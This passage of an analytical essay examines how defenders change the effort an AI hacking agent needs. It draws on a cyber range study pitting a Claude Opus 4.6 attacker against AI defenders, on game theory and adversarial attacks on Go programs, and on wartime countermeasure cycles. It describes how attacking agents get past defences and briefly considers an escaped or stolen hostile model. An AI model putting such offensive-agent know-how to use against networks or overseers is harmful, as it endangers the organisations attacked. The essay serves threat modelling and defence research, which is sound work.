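*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compared the same attacks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. The defender could read the network's logs, change passwords, stop programs, block traffic and disconnect machines.

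The researchers first ran hour-long sessions on two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, and counted how many marked targets the attacker captured. Without a defender, the attacker captured 6 of 6 on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one. The researchers then tried a defender on one important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a central defender that controlled all machines.

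The defender protecting one machine achieved little. On the small network it secured one of two web servers within five minutes, but the attacker used the same method on the other server, which had the same weakness, and still captured four targets. The defender delayed the first capture from 29 minutes to 53, or to 38 when alias2-mini was defending. On the large network the attacker captured 18 to 21 targets, depending on which machine the defender protected. In one version the defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached.

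When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing on either network, whichever model was defending. One central defender was enough to prevent any captures. On the small network, it secured all six machines within three minutes, long before the attacker would normally have captured its first target. An Opus 4.6 defender cost $2.81 for the session on the small network and $1.31 on the large one.

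These defenders won mainly by hardening quickly. On the large network, they blocked nearly all traffic to every machine before the attacker could establish itself, which made every server unreachable. A real company's customers and employees couldn't have used those servers either, but the researchers counted only captured targets, not lost service. As in the KTH experiment described earlier, disruption on this scale could outweigh the damage prevented.

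### Two longer contests

The researchers then moved to two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that sells them to military and government customers. The defender had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. The attacker had to discover the network on its own, though it could work for many hours.

The first exercise simulated a technology company with about 20 machines. Without a defender, the attacker took control of the company's accounts and 11 machines in 4 hours and 11 minutes, using default and reused passwords without exploiting any software flaws. An Opus 4.6 defender changed all the passwords in the company's central account system, which closed the attacker's original route. But the defender left the default passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker found one of the new passwords in that system's records. The attacker still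 took control of the company's accounts, but this took 12 hours and 9 minutes, and it held only six machines.

The agent had recovered the new password by about four and a half hours into the run, which continued for more than seven hours after that. The agent's memory may have added to the delay. In sessions longer than eight hours, the record of the attack approached the limit of what the model could read at once. The software then condensed the record and lost passwords and other findings, so the agent repeated work. A defender who only slows an agent down can therefore also add to the routine steps it has to take.

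With alias2-mini defending, the same attack took 4 hours and 45 minutes and reached 11 machines, which is close to the result with no defender. Alias2-mini, the weaker model, noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed no passwords, and after four hours it accidentally locked itself out of its own machine. Quick detection alone didn't make any of the attacker's steps hard, because the defender never removed a method the attacker needed.

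The second exercise simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. Without a defender, the attacker took control of both in about 48 hours over several sessions. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, the attacker failed to take control of any machine. The defender noticed it after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying other ways in without success. The researchers ended the run when it had become largely inactive.

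Against alias2-mini the attacker also took no machines, although this defender set up its blocking rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this to the protections already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker took three machines in the first undefended session, which lasted about as long. With so few sessions, some of the difference may be chance.

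### How far to trust the defended runs

The study's main weakness is its small number of runs. The two longer exercises have one run for each defender, and the researchers say that agents vary too much between runs for one to be enough. The tripled time in the company exercise could be partly luck. The undefended times also come from the best or combined results of several sessions.

Six of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which shares a name with the smaller defending model, alias2-mini. The other three work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two longer exercises. All nine therefore have a commercial interest in showing that AI defenders work and that ranges need them. They report alias2-mini's failure in detail, which counts in their favour. But their summary says that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, which omits their worse results. With one defender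 on the large network, the attacker captured 60 to 70% of the targets. Against alias2-mini in the company exercise, the attacker took as many machines as it had without a defender.

Two of the conditions favoured the defenders. First, they had a 30-minute head start, which the successful defender in the second exercise used to remove existing malicious software and tighten both organisations' firewalls. Second, although the researchers told the attacking agent to work quietly, it scanned the network and guessed passwords so often that the defender received thousands of alerts. The researchers conclude that their results probably overstate how well defenders would detect a real intruder.

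The attacker was also weaker than the ones AISI tested in December. Opus 4.6 completed only half the stages of The Last Ones on average, so an Astra model might have found a way past the defences that stopped it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect the contest to stay balanced because attackers and defenders can use the same improving models. They point to an earlier contest by Balassone and others, in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time and the two sides' results showed no statistically significant difference. The sides may still have been unequal, since a small contest can easily miss a real difference, and the earlier contest used simpler environments than the later study. The balance could also fail if defenders use older models, since they would gain nothing from the improvements.

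### Steps made hard, steps made slow and attempts ended

The table lists the main effect of opposition in each of the study's contests. Results for the two smaller networks were the same or nearly the same whichever of the two models defended them.

| Network and defender | Without a defender | With a defender | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one guarded | 6 targets | 4 targets | Slower, same method on another machine |
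| 6 machines, all guarded | 6 targets | 0 targets | Attempt ended |
| 30 machines, one guarded | 20 targets | 18 to 21 targets | Little or none |
| 30 machines, all guarded | 20 targets | 0 targets | Attempt ended |
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | One hard problem, long delay |
| Company, alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min | Little or none |
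| Two organisations, Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 6 h 53 min | Hard problems unsolved, attempt ended |
| Two organisations, alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 4 h 39 min | Stopped, probably by hardening |

The attacker did not solve one hard problem after another in any of these contests. The effective defenders made large changes early, and the attacker then either got past those changes or got no further. An attacker that got further might have drawn more responses, but these runs provide little evidence about a defender who keeps changing the network for days.

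The researchers also counted the different approaches the attacker tried to get past the defences. In the company exercise, it tried one against Opus 4.6 and none against alias2-mini. In the exercise with two organisations, it tried four against Opus 4.6 and six against alias2-mini. These counts give only a rough idea of the share of hard steps, because some of the approaches were probably familiar to the model. If the attacker took one step every 50 seconds, as in the invented plan, the shares are about 0.1%, 0.8% and 1.8% for the three runs in which it tried any. The attacker was a team of agents working in parallel, which would have taken more steps in the same time and made the shares smaller.

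The attacker achieved nothing in the runs with the two highest shares. Even these shares are probably too low, because a stuck attacker can keep doing routine things, such as rescanning the network.

### What the experiments imply about the cost ratio

Calculating an exact cost ratio would require the attacker's token count for each step, sorted by whether the attacker already had a method for that step. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report the defenders' costs but no token count for the attacker. AISI gives totals for whole runs, which allow only rough limits on the ratio.

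Opus 4.6 used about 14 times as many tokens per stage, on average, in the later stages of The Last Ones as in the earlier ones. This ratio compares stages, so it doesn't show how many more tokens a hard step takes than a routine one. Routine work in the later stages lowers the ratio, and tokens used on stages the agent never finished raise it.

The token totals for Zero Energy are hard to interpret because they probably consist mostly of text the model read rather than wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second, 13 times the writing speed assumed earlier. Rereading the record of the task at every step would account for most of the difference, although copies working in parallel could also contribute. The low price per token also suggests that most of the text was reread, because developers usually charge much less for that than for text a model writes.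 The median run cost about $2.30 per million tokens and an Opus run on The Last Ones about $0.85, well below the $5 assumed earlier.

At $2.30 per million tokens, the £150 that one model needed to find the attack path in AISI's own research platform would have bought about 87 million tokens, not the 40 million estimated earlier. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for the whole project, in which it tried several models.

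The duration of the runs gives a better limit on reasoning. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy writing continuously for 15.4 hours would produce about 5.5 million tokens, roughly one hard step in the invented plan. AISI refers to new techniques in the plural, so the median run probably contained at least two hard steps, averaging at most about 2.8 million tokens each. If a routine step takes 5,000 tokens, a hard step on this network would take GPT-6.2 Astra at most about 550 times as many tokens on average. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours, gives a limit of about 1,500 times.

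These limits depend on the assumed writing speed and routine step size, and on the agents not working in parallel. If the runs contained ten hard steps, the limit for GPT-6.2 Astra would fall to about 110. Routine work and waiting for tools would lower it further. The invented ratio of 1,000 is therefore probably too high for the newest model against this kind of hardening, but it may not be too high for a slightly older one.

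With a ratio of 550 and the shares of hard steps from the defended runs, the cost formula gives a total about 1.6 to 11 times the unopposed total. This is only an indication of scale, because it combines one model's reasoning on an unwatched network with another model's behaviour against defenders.

All these estimates use successful runs, but the tokens used in failed attempts matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy and the attacker in the exercise with two organisations solved no problems, so we can't calculate their tokens per solved problem, and they would have used as many tokens as their operators allowed. Counting failed attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview used up to 333 million tokens for each complete attack on The Last Ones, and the later version used up to 167 million.

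## Whether a prepared strategy can withstand an opponent who adapts

The attacking agents in those experiments reasoned during the contest. An attacker could also do most of its reasoning beforehand and then follow a prepared strategy. The danger is that the defender learns the strategy and prepares for it. But game theory shows that some contests have a strategy that works equally well even if the opponent knows it.

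### The two-route game

Suppose an attacker can reach a target by route A or route B, and a defender can guard only one of them. The attacker always succeeds on an unguarded route. The table gives the attacker's chance of success in each case.

| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes A | 20% | 100% |
| Attacker takes B | 100% | 50% |

If the attacker always takes the same route, the defender will guard it, and the attacker will succeed 20% of the time on route A or 50% on route B. The attacker does better by choosing the route with a fair coin toss. The attack then succeeds 60% of the time if the defender guards A and 75% if the defender guards B, so the attacker can count on at least 60%.

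An unfair coin is better still. If the attacker takes A with probability p, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8p when the defender guards A and 0.5 + 0.5p when the defender guards B. Both equal 9/13, or about 69%, when p is 5/13. The defender can hold the attacker to 9/13 on either route by guarding A 5/13 of the time, so neither player can improve on this result if the other plays this way.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which shows that such a solution exists for every game with two players and a finite number of strategies in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The attacker can therefore do one calculation and then roll a 13-sided die at every attempt, taking A on the numbers one to five. The defender gains nothing by finding out about the die. Luttwak's general takes the bad road because the enemy expects him on the good one, but an attacker using the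 die doesn't need to outguess the defender.

If a careless defender always guards B, the attacker with the die still succeeds 69% of the time, whereas an attacker who had noticed the habit would take A and always succeed. So reasoning about the opponent can help in this game, but the attacker doesn't need it.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem guarantees the best result available against a good opponent, but that result may be poor. A plan that needs five such steps in a row succeeds only about 16% of the time.

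A prepared strategy also covers only the game that the attacker solved. Suppose the defender improves its guard so that no attempt on a guarded B succeeds. An attacker who keeps rolling the old die then succeeds only 38% of the time, because the defender will always guard B. The best strategy is now to take A with probability 5/9, which guarantees 56%. The arithmetic is as easy as before. The hard part is noticing the change and learning the new percentages, probably by failing a few times. After that the attacker can go back to rolling dice, so a single change by the defender causes a short burst of reasoning.

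Programs that learn by playing against themselves can cope badly when an opponent takes away some of their moves. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this in small games, mostly simplified poker. Removing carefully chosen moves did 2.2 times as much harm as removing moves at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the programs recover. These games are tiny, but the adversary's advantage from choosing which moves to remove grew with the size of the game.

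### Why planning against an opponent is harder in principle

When there is no opponent, a plan can be a list of moves, and anyone can check a 20-move plan by going through the list. If an opponent can answer each move in two ways, a complete plan has to specify what to do after every sequence of answers, and 20 moves allow 1,048,576 sequences.

Complexity theory, which studies how the computing a problem needs grows with its size, suggests that an opponent can make a problem much harder. Finding true-or-false values for the variables that make a logical formula true may be difficult, but checking a proposed answer is quick. Problems with quickly checkable answers form a class called NP. If an opponent sets every second variable, the problem becomes whether the first player can make the formula true whatever the opponent does. This problem, called the quantified Boolean formula problem, is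 among the hardest in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and whose problems need only moderate memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Most theorists think the hardest PSPACE problems are harder than any in NP, though nobody has proved it. For chess on boards of any size, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially as the board gets bigger.

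These results concern perfect play in the worst case, so they give only limited support to the view that opposition makes nearly every step hard. Good chess players choose sound moves without examining every reply. The results also cover only the difficulty of finding a strategy, and following it may just require looking up the next move. The number of possibilities grows just as quickly for the defender, who will rarely find the perfect reply to an imperfect plan.

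### Poker and the value of thinking during play

Poker is a good test of how far preparation can go because players hide their cards, have to bluff, and can face a huge number of situations. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10<sup>13</sup> decision points, and researchers have nearly solved it in advance. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has 10<sup>161</sup>, far more than any computer can store.

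*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how the program Libratus handled the larger game. Libratus first prepared a strategy, the "blueprint", for a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only certain bet sizes. It did this by playing the simplified game against itself, keeping a running score of how much better each rejected action would have done, and choosing actions with higher scores more often. In a real match, it normally followed the blueprint for the first two of the four betting rounds. From the third round on, it calculated a new, more detailed strategy for the current situation, and recalculated whenever the opponent bet an amount that the last calculation had left out.

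Brown and Sandholm tested what fresh calculation added by playing versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program and the strongest until then. They measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind, a compulsory opening bet, per hand. The blueprint alone lost by 8 (±15), while Libratus with fresh calculation won by 63 (±28). The difference of about 71 is large, since Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two nearest rivals by 12 and 24. But part of it came from flaws in the blueprint that a simple fix could remove. When Brown and Sandholm deleted the least likely actions from the blueprint's later rounds, it won by 18, so fresh calculation added about 45 to the best version of the prepared strategy.

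In January 2017, the full program beat four leading professionals by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. The professionals spent 20 days looking for bets that the blueprint handled badly. Each night, the program calculated replies to some of the first-round bet sizes that they had used most and that were furthest from those in the blueprint. Any reply that was ready by morning became part of the prepared strategy, which closed that gap for all future opponents.

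Fresh calculation can also make a strategy easier to exploit. A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, used poker games small enough to calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. In one of them, the blueprint lost 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand to that opponent. The best form of fresh calculation cut the loss to 9. A simpler form raised it to 397 because it assumed that the opponent had been playing according to the blueprint, which a perfect opponent would not do. The simpler form did well in most of the other games, so its users might not discover the weakness until someone exploited it.

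When information is hidden, the right move depends on options the opponent has already turned down. In Brown and Sandholm's example, only one player sees the result of a coin toss. That player can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents on heads and losing 50 cents on tails, or challenge the other player to guess, winning a dollar if the guess is wrong and losing one if it is right. The guesser should say heads a quarter of the time. If the sale prices were swapped, the guesser should say heads three quarters of the time, although the guessing part of the game would be the same. An agent that recalculates only the current step, ignoring the options already turned down, can therefore be exploited in ways that an agent following a good overall plan can't.

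Libratus used the same method for all its calculations during play. Opposition made its steps take more computation than looking up an answer, but it didn't have to invent a new way of playing poker in the middle of a hand. In the formula for the effort a plan takes, this raises r, the effort of a routine step, and leaves q unchanged.

### Six players at the table

The minimax guarantee disappears when there are more than two players. Each player may calculate a good solution, but the solutions may not fit together. Brown and Sandholm give an example in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, the 2019 paper on their next program, Pluribus. Lemonade sellers on a ring all want to stand as far apart as possible. Spacing themselves evenly is a solution, but there are infinitely many ways to do it, so sellers who each choose their own will probably end up unevenly spaced.

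Pluribus still won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand against five professionals over 10,000 hands, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*. It followed its blueprint only in the first betting round and searched for a better strategy after that. It never adjusted to the habits of particular opponents. The blueprint took eight days to compute on one server, and Brown and Sandholm estimate that this cost about $144 in cloud computing. Good preparation can be cheap when the rules of the game are known exactly, because the program can practise against itself as often as needed.

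### StarCraft II, Stratego and Generals.io

StarCraft II looks more like a war. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map that they can see only in part. AlphaStar, which DeepMind described in Nature in 2019, used a neural network to choose each action from the state of the game, without searching ahead. DeepMind had trained it first on human games and then in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find the others' weaknesses, which meant that much of the reasoning about opponents took place before the matches. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played them anonymously online, so they had little opportunity to study it.

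Later programs repeated the result in other games with hidden information. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned to play the board game Stratego at human-expert level without search. Players can't see which pieces their opponent has placed where. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Stratego has around 10<sup>535</sup> possible game states and that DeepNash ranked third among expert players on the Gravon games platform.

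In the most recent example, a human had more time to adapt. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first had 256 games to find a weakness and still lost almost three quarters of them.

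### The blind spot in Go programs

A human opponent may simply be bad at finding the weaknesses of a prepared strategy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It never saw KataGo's internal workings, but it could query KataGo's network to find out how it would play in any position. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

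The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though the adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically did not detect the threat until about a move before the capture. An expert player on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

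KataGo combines a trained network with search, measured by the number of positions it examines per move. It lost 97% of games at 4,096 positions, 82% at a million, and 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Roughly 2,400 times as much search lowered its loss rate by only 25 percentage points. This is a reason for caution about using the cost ratio to predict whether an agent that reasons in tokens will succeed, because an agent with a blind spot can use 1,000 times as many tokens on a step and still get it wrong.

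KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary won almost no games against this improved version. After further training, about half as much as it had originally received, it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested this defence again, along with two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each version. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

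| Version of the defending program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network, no special training | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on the trick, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on the trick, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on the trick, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on the trick, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
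| Nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Humans handle these variations easily, but the programs had apparently learned to avoid particular rings without learning what a ring is. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine rounds of mutual training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, but each defence left nearby variations open.

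Poker programs aim at the solution that von Neumann's theorem describes, and in small games researchers can check how close they come. The Go program KataGo learned by playing copies of itself, which shared its blind spot and so never exploited it. So a program can be far better than any human on average and still have no guarantee against an opponent who studies it.

Either an intruder or a defender could be in KataGo's position. A hostile agent that follows a prepared strategy would be vulnerable if its defenders could practise against a copy of it. If the agent is a model that escaped or was stolen, its developer might be able to do this. Without a copy, defenders would have to learn from the few attacks they observe. Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other Go programs that it had not trained on. But an automated defender with a blind spot is vulnerable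 in the same way, and if it is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy to practise against.

### Defenders who act at random

Defenders can randomise too. *QFlip* (2019) describes a game called FlipIt, in which two players compete for one resource, such as a server. Either can seize it at any time, but each move carries a penalty, and neither sees the other's moves as they happen. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a simple version in which both players move at regular intervals after a random start.

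Suppose the defender resets the server every ten days and the intruder retakes it every two. One in five of the intruder's two-day intervals contains a reset, which comes halfway through on average. The defender therefore holds the server for half of one fifth of the time, or 10%, and the intruder holds it the other 90%. If 4.8 hours of control is just enough to justify the effort of retaking the server, the intruder's best interval is two days. If the defender resets the server daily, the intruder should retake it about every 15 hours and will hold it 68% of the time. Once resets come more often than every 9.6 hours, which is twice the break-even time of 4.8 hours, no regular schedule justifies the effort and the intruder should give up.

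This requires very little thought from the intruder, who works out an interval once and then repeats a known action. Frequent resets reduce its gains and may drive it out, but they don't create hard steps while the old way in still works. If each reset also closed the way in, the intruder would need nearly 14 hours of reasoning every time, on the earlier assumptions. If an hour of reasoning offsets an hour of control, the defender could then drive it out by resetting a little more often than every 28 hours, about a third as often as it would need to if the old way in still worked.

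If a defender resets a server at regular intervals, an intruder who discovers the time of one reset can retake the server just after each later one. The defender can prevent this by randomizing the intervals so that the time of the last reset gives no clue to the next. The intruder then gains nothing by studying the timing. Randomizing has the same effect in the two-route game, where a defender who guards A 5/13 of the time makes both routes equally good for the attacker, who then does no better by planning carefully than by tossing a coin.

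The defender can even announce a random strategy in advance. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a contest of this kind over several machines. A defender who announces that it will always guard B loses the two-route game, but one who announces the right odds for guarding each route gives up nothing, since the attacker still doesn't know where the guard will be today. The best random defence lowers the attacker's success rate without making the attacker think harder. Defenders who want to use up an attacker's tokens need another approach, such as taking away its methods.

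### How real conflicts resemble these games

Parts of an intrusion do resemble the solved games. An intruder often has to choose between a few known options, such as which of two accounts to use or whether to act by day or at night, against a defender who can't watch everything. Both sides hide information, as in poker, and both can gain by being unpredictable. If the target runs standard software, the intruder can practise on its own copy, as Libratus practised against itself. An agent could use a prepared strategy for thousands of such choices with almost no effort on each.

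A poker player who loses a hand gets another one, and Libratus could lose tens of thousands of hands and still win the match, but an intruder who fails once may lose its access for good. If every failure in the two-route game ended the campaign, an attacker who played perfectly would average only 2.25 successes before being caught.

The two sides' interests are also not exactly opposed, so von Neumann's guarantee doesn't apply in its simple form. When the automatic defender in the KTH experiment disconnected healthy machines, the company lost the use of them and the attacker gained nothing. An attacker can still secure a minimum by assuming that the defender cares only about hurting it, but that may be far too cautious against a company that hesitates to shut anything down. Real contests also often involve more than two sides. The software's supplier, the police or the company that runs the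 attacker's AI model may step in, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts behind the espionage campaign.

The most important difference from poker is that nobody has a complete list of the moves possible on a real network. When a professional bet an amount that Libratus had not prepared for, the program could still calculate a reply, because every possible bet was a number between limits it knew. A network defender can do something of a kind that no earlier calculation included, as defenders in war have often done. The attacker may then be unable to calculate a reply until it has learned what the new defence is and what it does.

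## How long a working method lasts in war and in software

Identifying a new defence can take a long time. In 1943 the German navy needed about seven months to identify one Allied radar used in the contest over the Bay of Biscay, off western France. That contest is a good case for measuring the countermeasure cycle because both sides left monthly records and the cycle centred on one routine act. German submarines, or U-boats, had to surface to recharge their batteries, and each new radar or radar detector changed how dangerous that was.

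### Crossing the Bay

After Germany occupied France in 1940, its U-boats sailed from French ports across the Bay of Biscay to attack Atlantic convoys. They used diesel engines on the surface and batteries under water. In *Offensive Search*, a chapter of a US Navy report on the submarine war, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) calculated that a U-boat staying on the surface at 10 knots would cross a 300-mile band of patrolled water in 30 hours. One that stayed submerged 90% of the time would spend only 13 hours on the surface but take 125 hours to cross.

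British aircraft began regular patrols of the Bay of Biscay in September 1941, and by December the U-boats were surfacing only at night. Radar could find them in the dark, but it lost them in the last mile or so, when the crew needed to aim. A British squadron leader, Humphrey Leigh, solved this outside official channels with a searchlight mounted under the aircraft. Bombers carrying his light and a radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres were flying over the Bay by June 1942.

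The Germans countered Allied radar with Metox, a French radio receiver that picked up the radar's signal early enough for a U-boat to dive. They began fitting it to U-boats in the summer of 1942 and finished by December. Between February and April 1943 the Allies introduced a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect.

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, then tried several new tactics. In April he told crews to surface by day and fight back with anti-aircraft guns. In June he had them cross in groups of three to five, because a patrol aircraft carried only enough weapons to destroy one boat. The British began flying in loose formation, so an aircraft that found a group could summon the others. In July Dönitz ordered the boats to stay submerged as much as possible.

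### Measuring the cycle

The number of sightings alone is a poor measure of how well the aircraft were doing, because it also depends on how many U-boats were crossing and how much the aircraft flew. Wartime analysts corrected for both with the operational sweep rate:

sweep rate = sightings ÷ (U-boats per square mile × flying hours).

The result is the area a perfect searcher would have had to cover each hour to find as many boats. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, recalculated it using Dönitz's records of where his boats were. In January 1943, for example, aircraft flew 3,130 hours over 130,000 square miles containing an average of 6.77 U-boats and made 10 sightings, which gives about 61 square miles an hour. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other months in McCue's data.

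| Month | Situation | Sightings | Crossings | Sweep rate (square miles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1942 | Night radar with searchlights | 39 | 70 | 213 |
| October 1942 | Metox spreading through the fleet | 18 | 87 | 61 |
| January 1943 | Metox on all boats | 10 | 87 | 61 |
| May 1943 | 10-centimetre radar fully in use | 98 | 112 | 210 |
| August 1943 | U-boats submerged as much as possible | 7 | 43 | 24 |
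| January 1944 | Early 10-centimetre receivers in use | 22 | 97 | 51 |

Night radar with searchlights therefore worked well for about four months. The 10-centimetre radar worked for about six, until the U-boats stayed under water. If the countermeasure is taken to be a receiver that could reliably detect the radar, the cycle lasted 14 months from the radar's introduction, because the Germans did not have such a receiver until April 1944.

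McCue also looked for a typical cycle in the monthly figures and concluded that one side or the other changed the contest about every five months, though the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. The advantage from an average innovation disappeared after only one or two months, usually before the other side had produced a new device. McCue suggests several possible reasons, including a quick change of tactics by the other side and overconfidence in the new equipment.

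Other things also affected the sweep rate. Days were longer when the British introduced their radars, but McCue found that daylight explained only 14% of the variation. The Allies could also read U-boat radio messages for most of 1943, which probably helped aircrews know where to look.

The value of Metox is uncertain too. Sternhell and Thorndike, in *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, compared the Bay with the waters around Trinidad, where the sweep rate fell from about 500 to about 100 square miles an hour between August 1942 and January 1943. It fell about as much for aircraft that were not using radar, which Metox could not detect, so U-boats there had probably just become more cautious. In the Bay, the searchlights may have frightened crews into surfacing by day, when they were easier to find, and part of Metox's effect may have been to give them the confidence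 to surface at night again.

The Germans' most durable countermeasure was the snorkel, an air pipe that let a U-boat run its diesels just below the surface. Dutch engineers had invented it before the war, and the Germans began fitting it early in 1944. In one area near the British Isles, aircraft flew 19,360 hours between November 1944 and March 1945 and made only 16 night-time contacts. Sternhell and Thorndike calculate that radar searched a strip about a tenth of a mile wide for snorkels, roughly 1% of the width it searched for surfaced boats. When the war ended, the Allies still had no good way to counter the snorkel from the air. U-boats could again recharge their batteries fairly safely, but they were slow underwater and much less dangerous to convoys.

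### Who worked out the answers

A small number of people did most of the new thinking. Leigh designed his light, laboratories designed the radars, and the operational research section that advised the British patrols included two Nobel Prize winners and five Fellows of the Royal Society. On the German side, Dönitz and his technical staff decided how boats should cross and sent new rules by radio, sometimes to boats already at sea. The crews mostly followed a drill. When an operator heard a radar signal, he gave the alarm and the boat dived.

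From February 1943 to January 1944, U-boats made 970 crossings by Dönitz's count. In that time he changed the rules for crossing four or five times, and his technicians worked mainly on one problem, the new radar. Each crossing involved many actions, so only a tiny share of them needed new reasoning. This is close to what the burst view predicts when a central staff can share a solution with everyone.

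But the staff spent a long time on the problem, mostly because they did not know what it was. In March 1943 the German air force captured a 10-centimetre radar at Rotterdam, from an aircraft that was not hunting submarines. The air force's scientists soon understood how it worked, but the U-boat command did not connect the radar with its losses until September. Meanwhile it suspected that the Allies were detecting the boats' heat, and tried special paints that turned out to make the hulls easier to see on radar. It then decided that aircraft were homing in on radio waves from the Metox receiver, and banned it. An early receiver for the 10-centimetre band, introduced in May, was so insensitive that it detected nothing, which persuaded the Germans that no such radar was in use.

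An AI agent could make the same mistake. If it loses access to a server, the defender may have detected the intrusion, or an administrator may have done routine maintenance. A defender who hides the reason for a change can make the agent spend much longer on a hard step without making more steps hard.

The Allies also misjudged their opponent. When several squadrons heard reports of a 10-centimetre receiver in December 1943, they made matters worse by deciding on their own to switch their radar off. Sternhell and Thorndike estimated from earlier months that night flights over the Bay between October 1943 and January 1944 should have produced 149 contacts. Crews sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 probable ones vanished from the radar before the crew could see them. Even if the receiver caused the whole shortfall, it reduced sightings by 69%, and radar still found several times as many boats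 as searching by eye under most conditions.

Britain's Coastal Command, which flew the patrols, had used a better test in September 1941, when some people suspected that U-boats were already detecting the radar of the time. For a short period, aircraft turned their radar off on alternate weeks. They made three contacts in 528 hours with it off and eight in 541 hours with it on. Contacts were few, but they gave no sign that the radar was warning U-boats away. An attacker can run a similar check to avoid inventing a replacement for a method that still works.

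### Jamming in Ukraine

American-made Excalibur artillery shells steer to their targets using GPS signals. The signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. According to Kyiv Post, confidential Ukrainian reports covering nearly 3,000 shells showed that the share hitting their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, although the data for later months were incomplete.

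Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, described a faster decline in a statement to Congress in March 2024. He said the shells' hit rate fell from 70% when Ukraine first used them to 6% after six weeks, and that a new weapon system is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge (quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system*, 2024).

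The two accounts can't both describe the same decline. Assuming a steady fall, the rate halved about every 12 days on Patt's figures and about every two months on the Ukrainian ones. The Ukrainian figures are probably the better guide to Excalibur because they rest on a count of shells. Patt's two-week figure is one expert's estimate for new weapons in general. Even by the Ukrainian figures, the shell lost most of its effectiveness within seven months.

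A gun crew needs about two shells for each hit at a hit rate of 55%, and about 17 at 6%. Firing the extra 15 takes no new thought, so jamming at first added routine work. Eventually each hit cost too much. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the Ukrainian military stopped using the shells, according to two artillery commanders.

The same jamming also weakened other American weapons that rely on GPS, including guided rockets and, according to one of the Ukrainian reports, a ground-launched bomb. An army that had stocked all of them would have had several methods, but one Russian countermeasure worked against them all. Similarly, an intruder with ten methods that need the same password would lose all ten if the password were changed.

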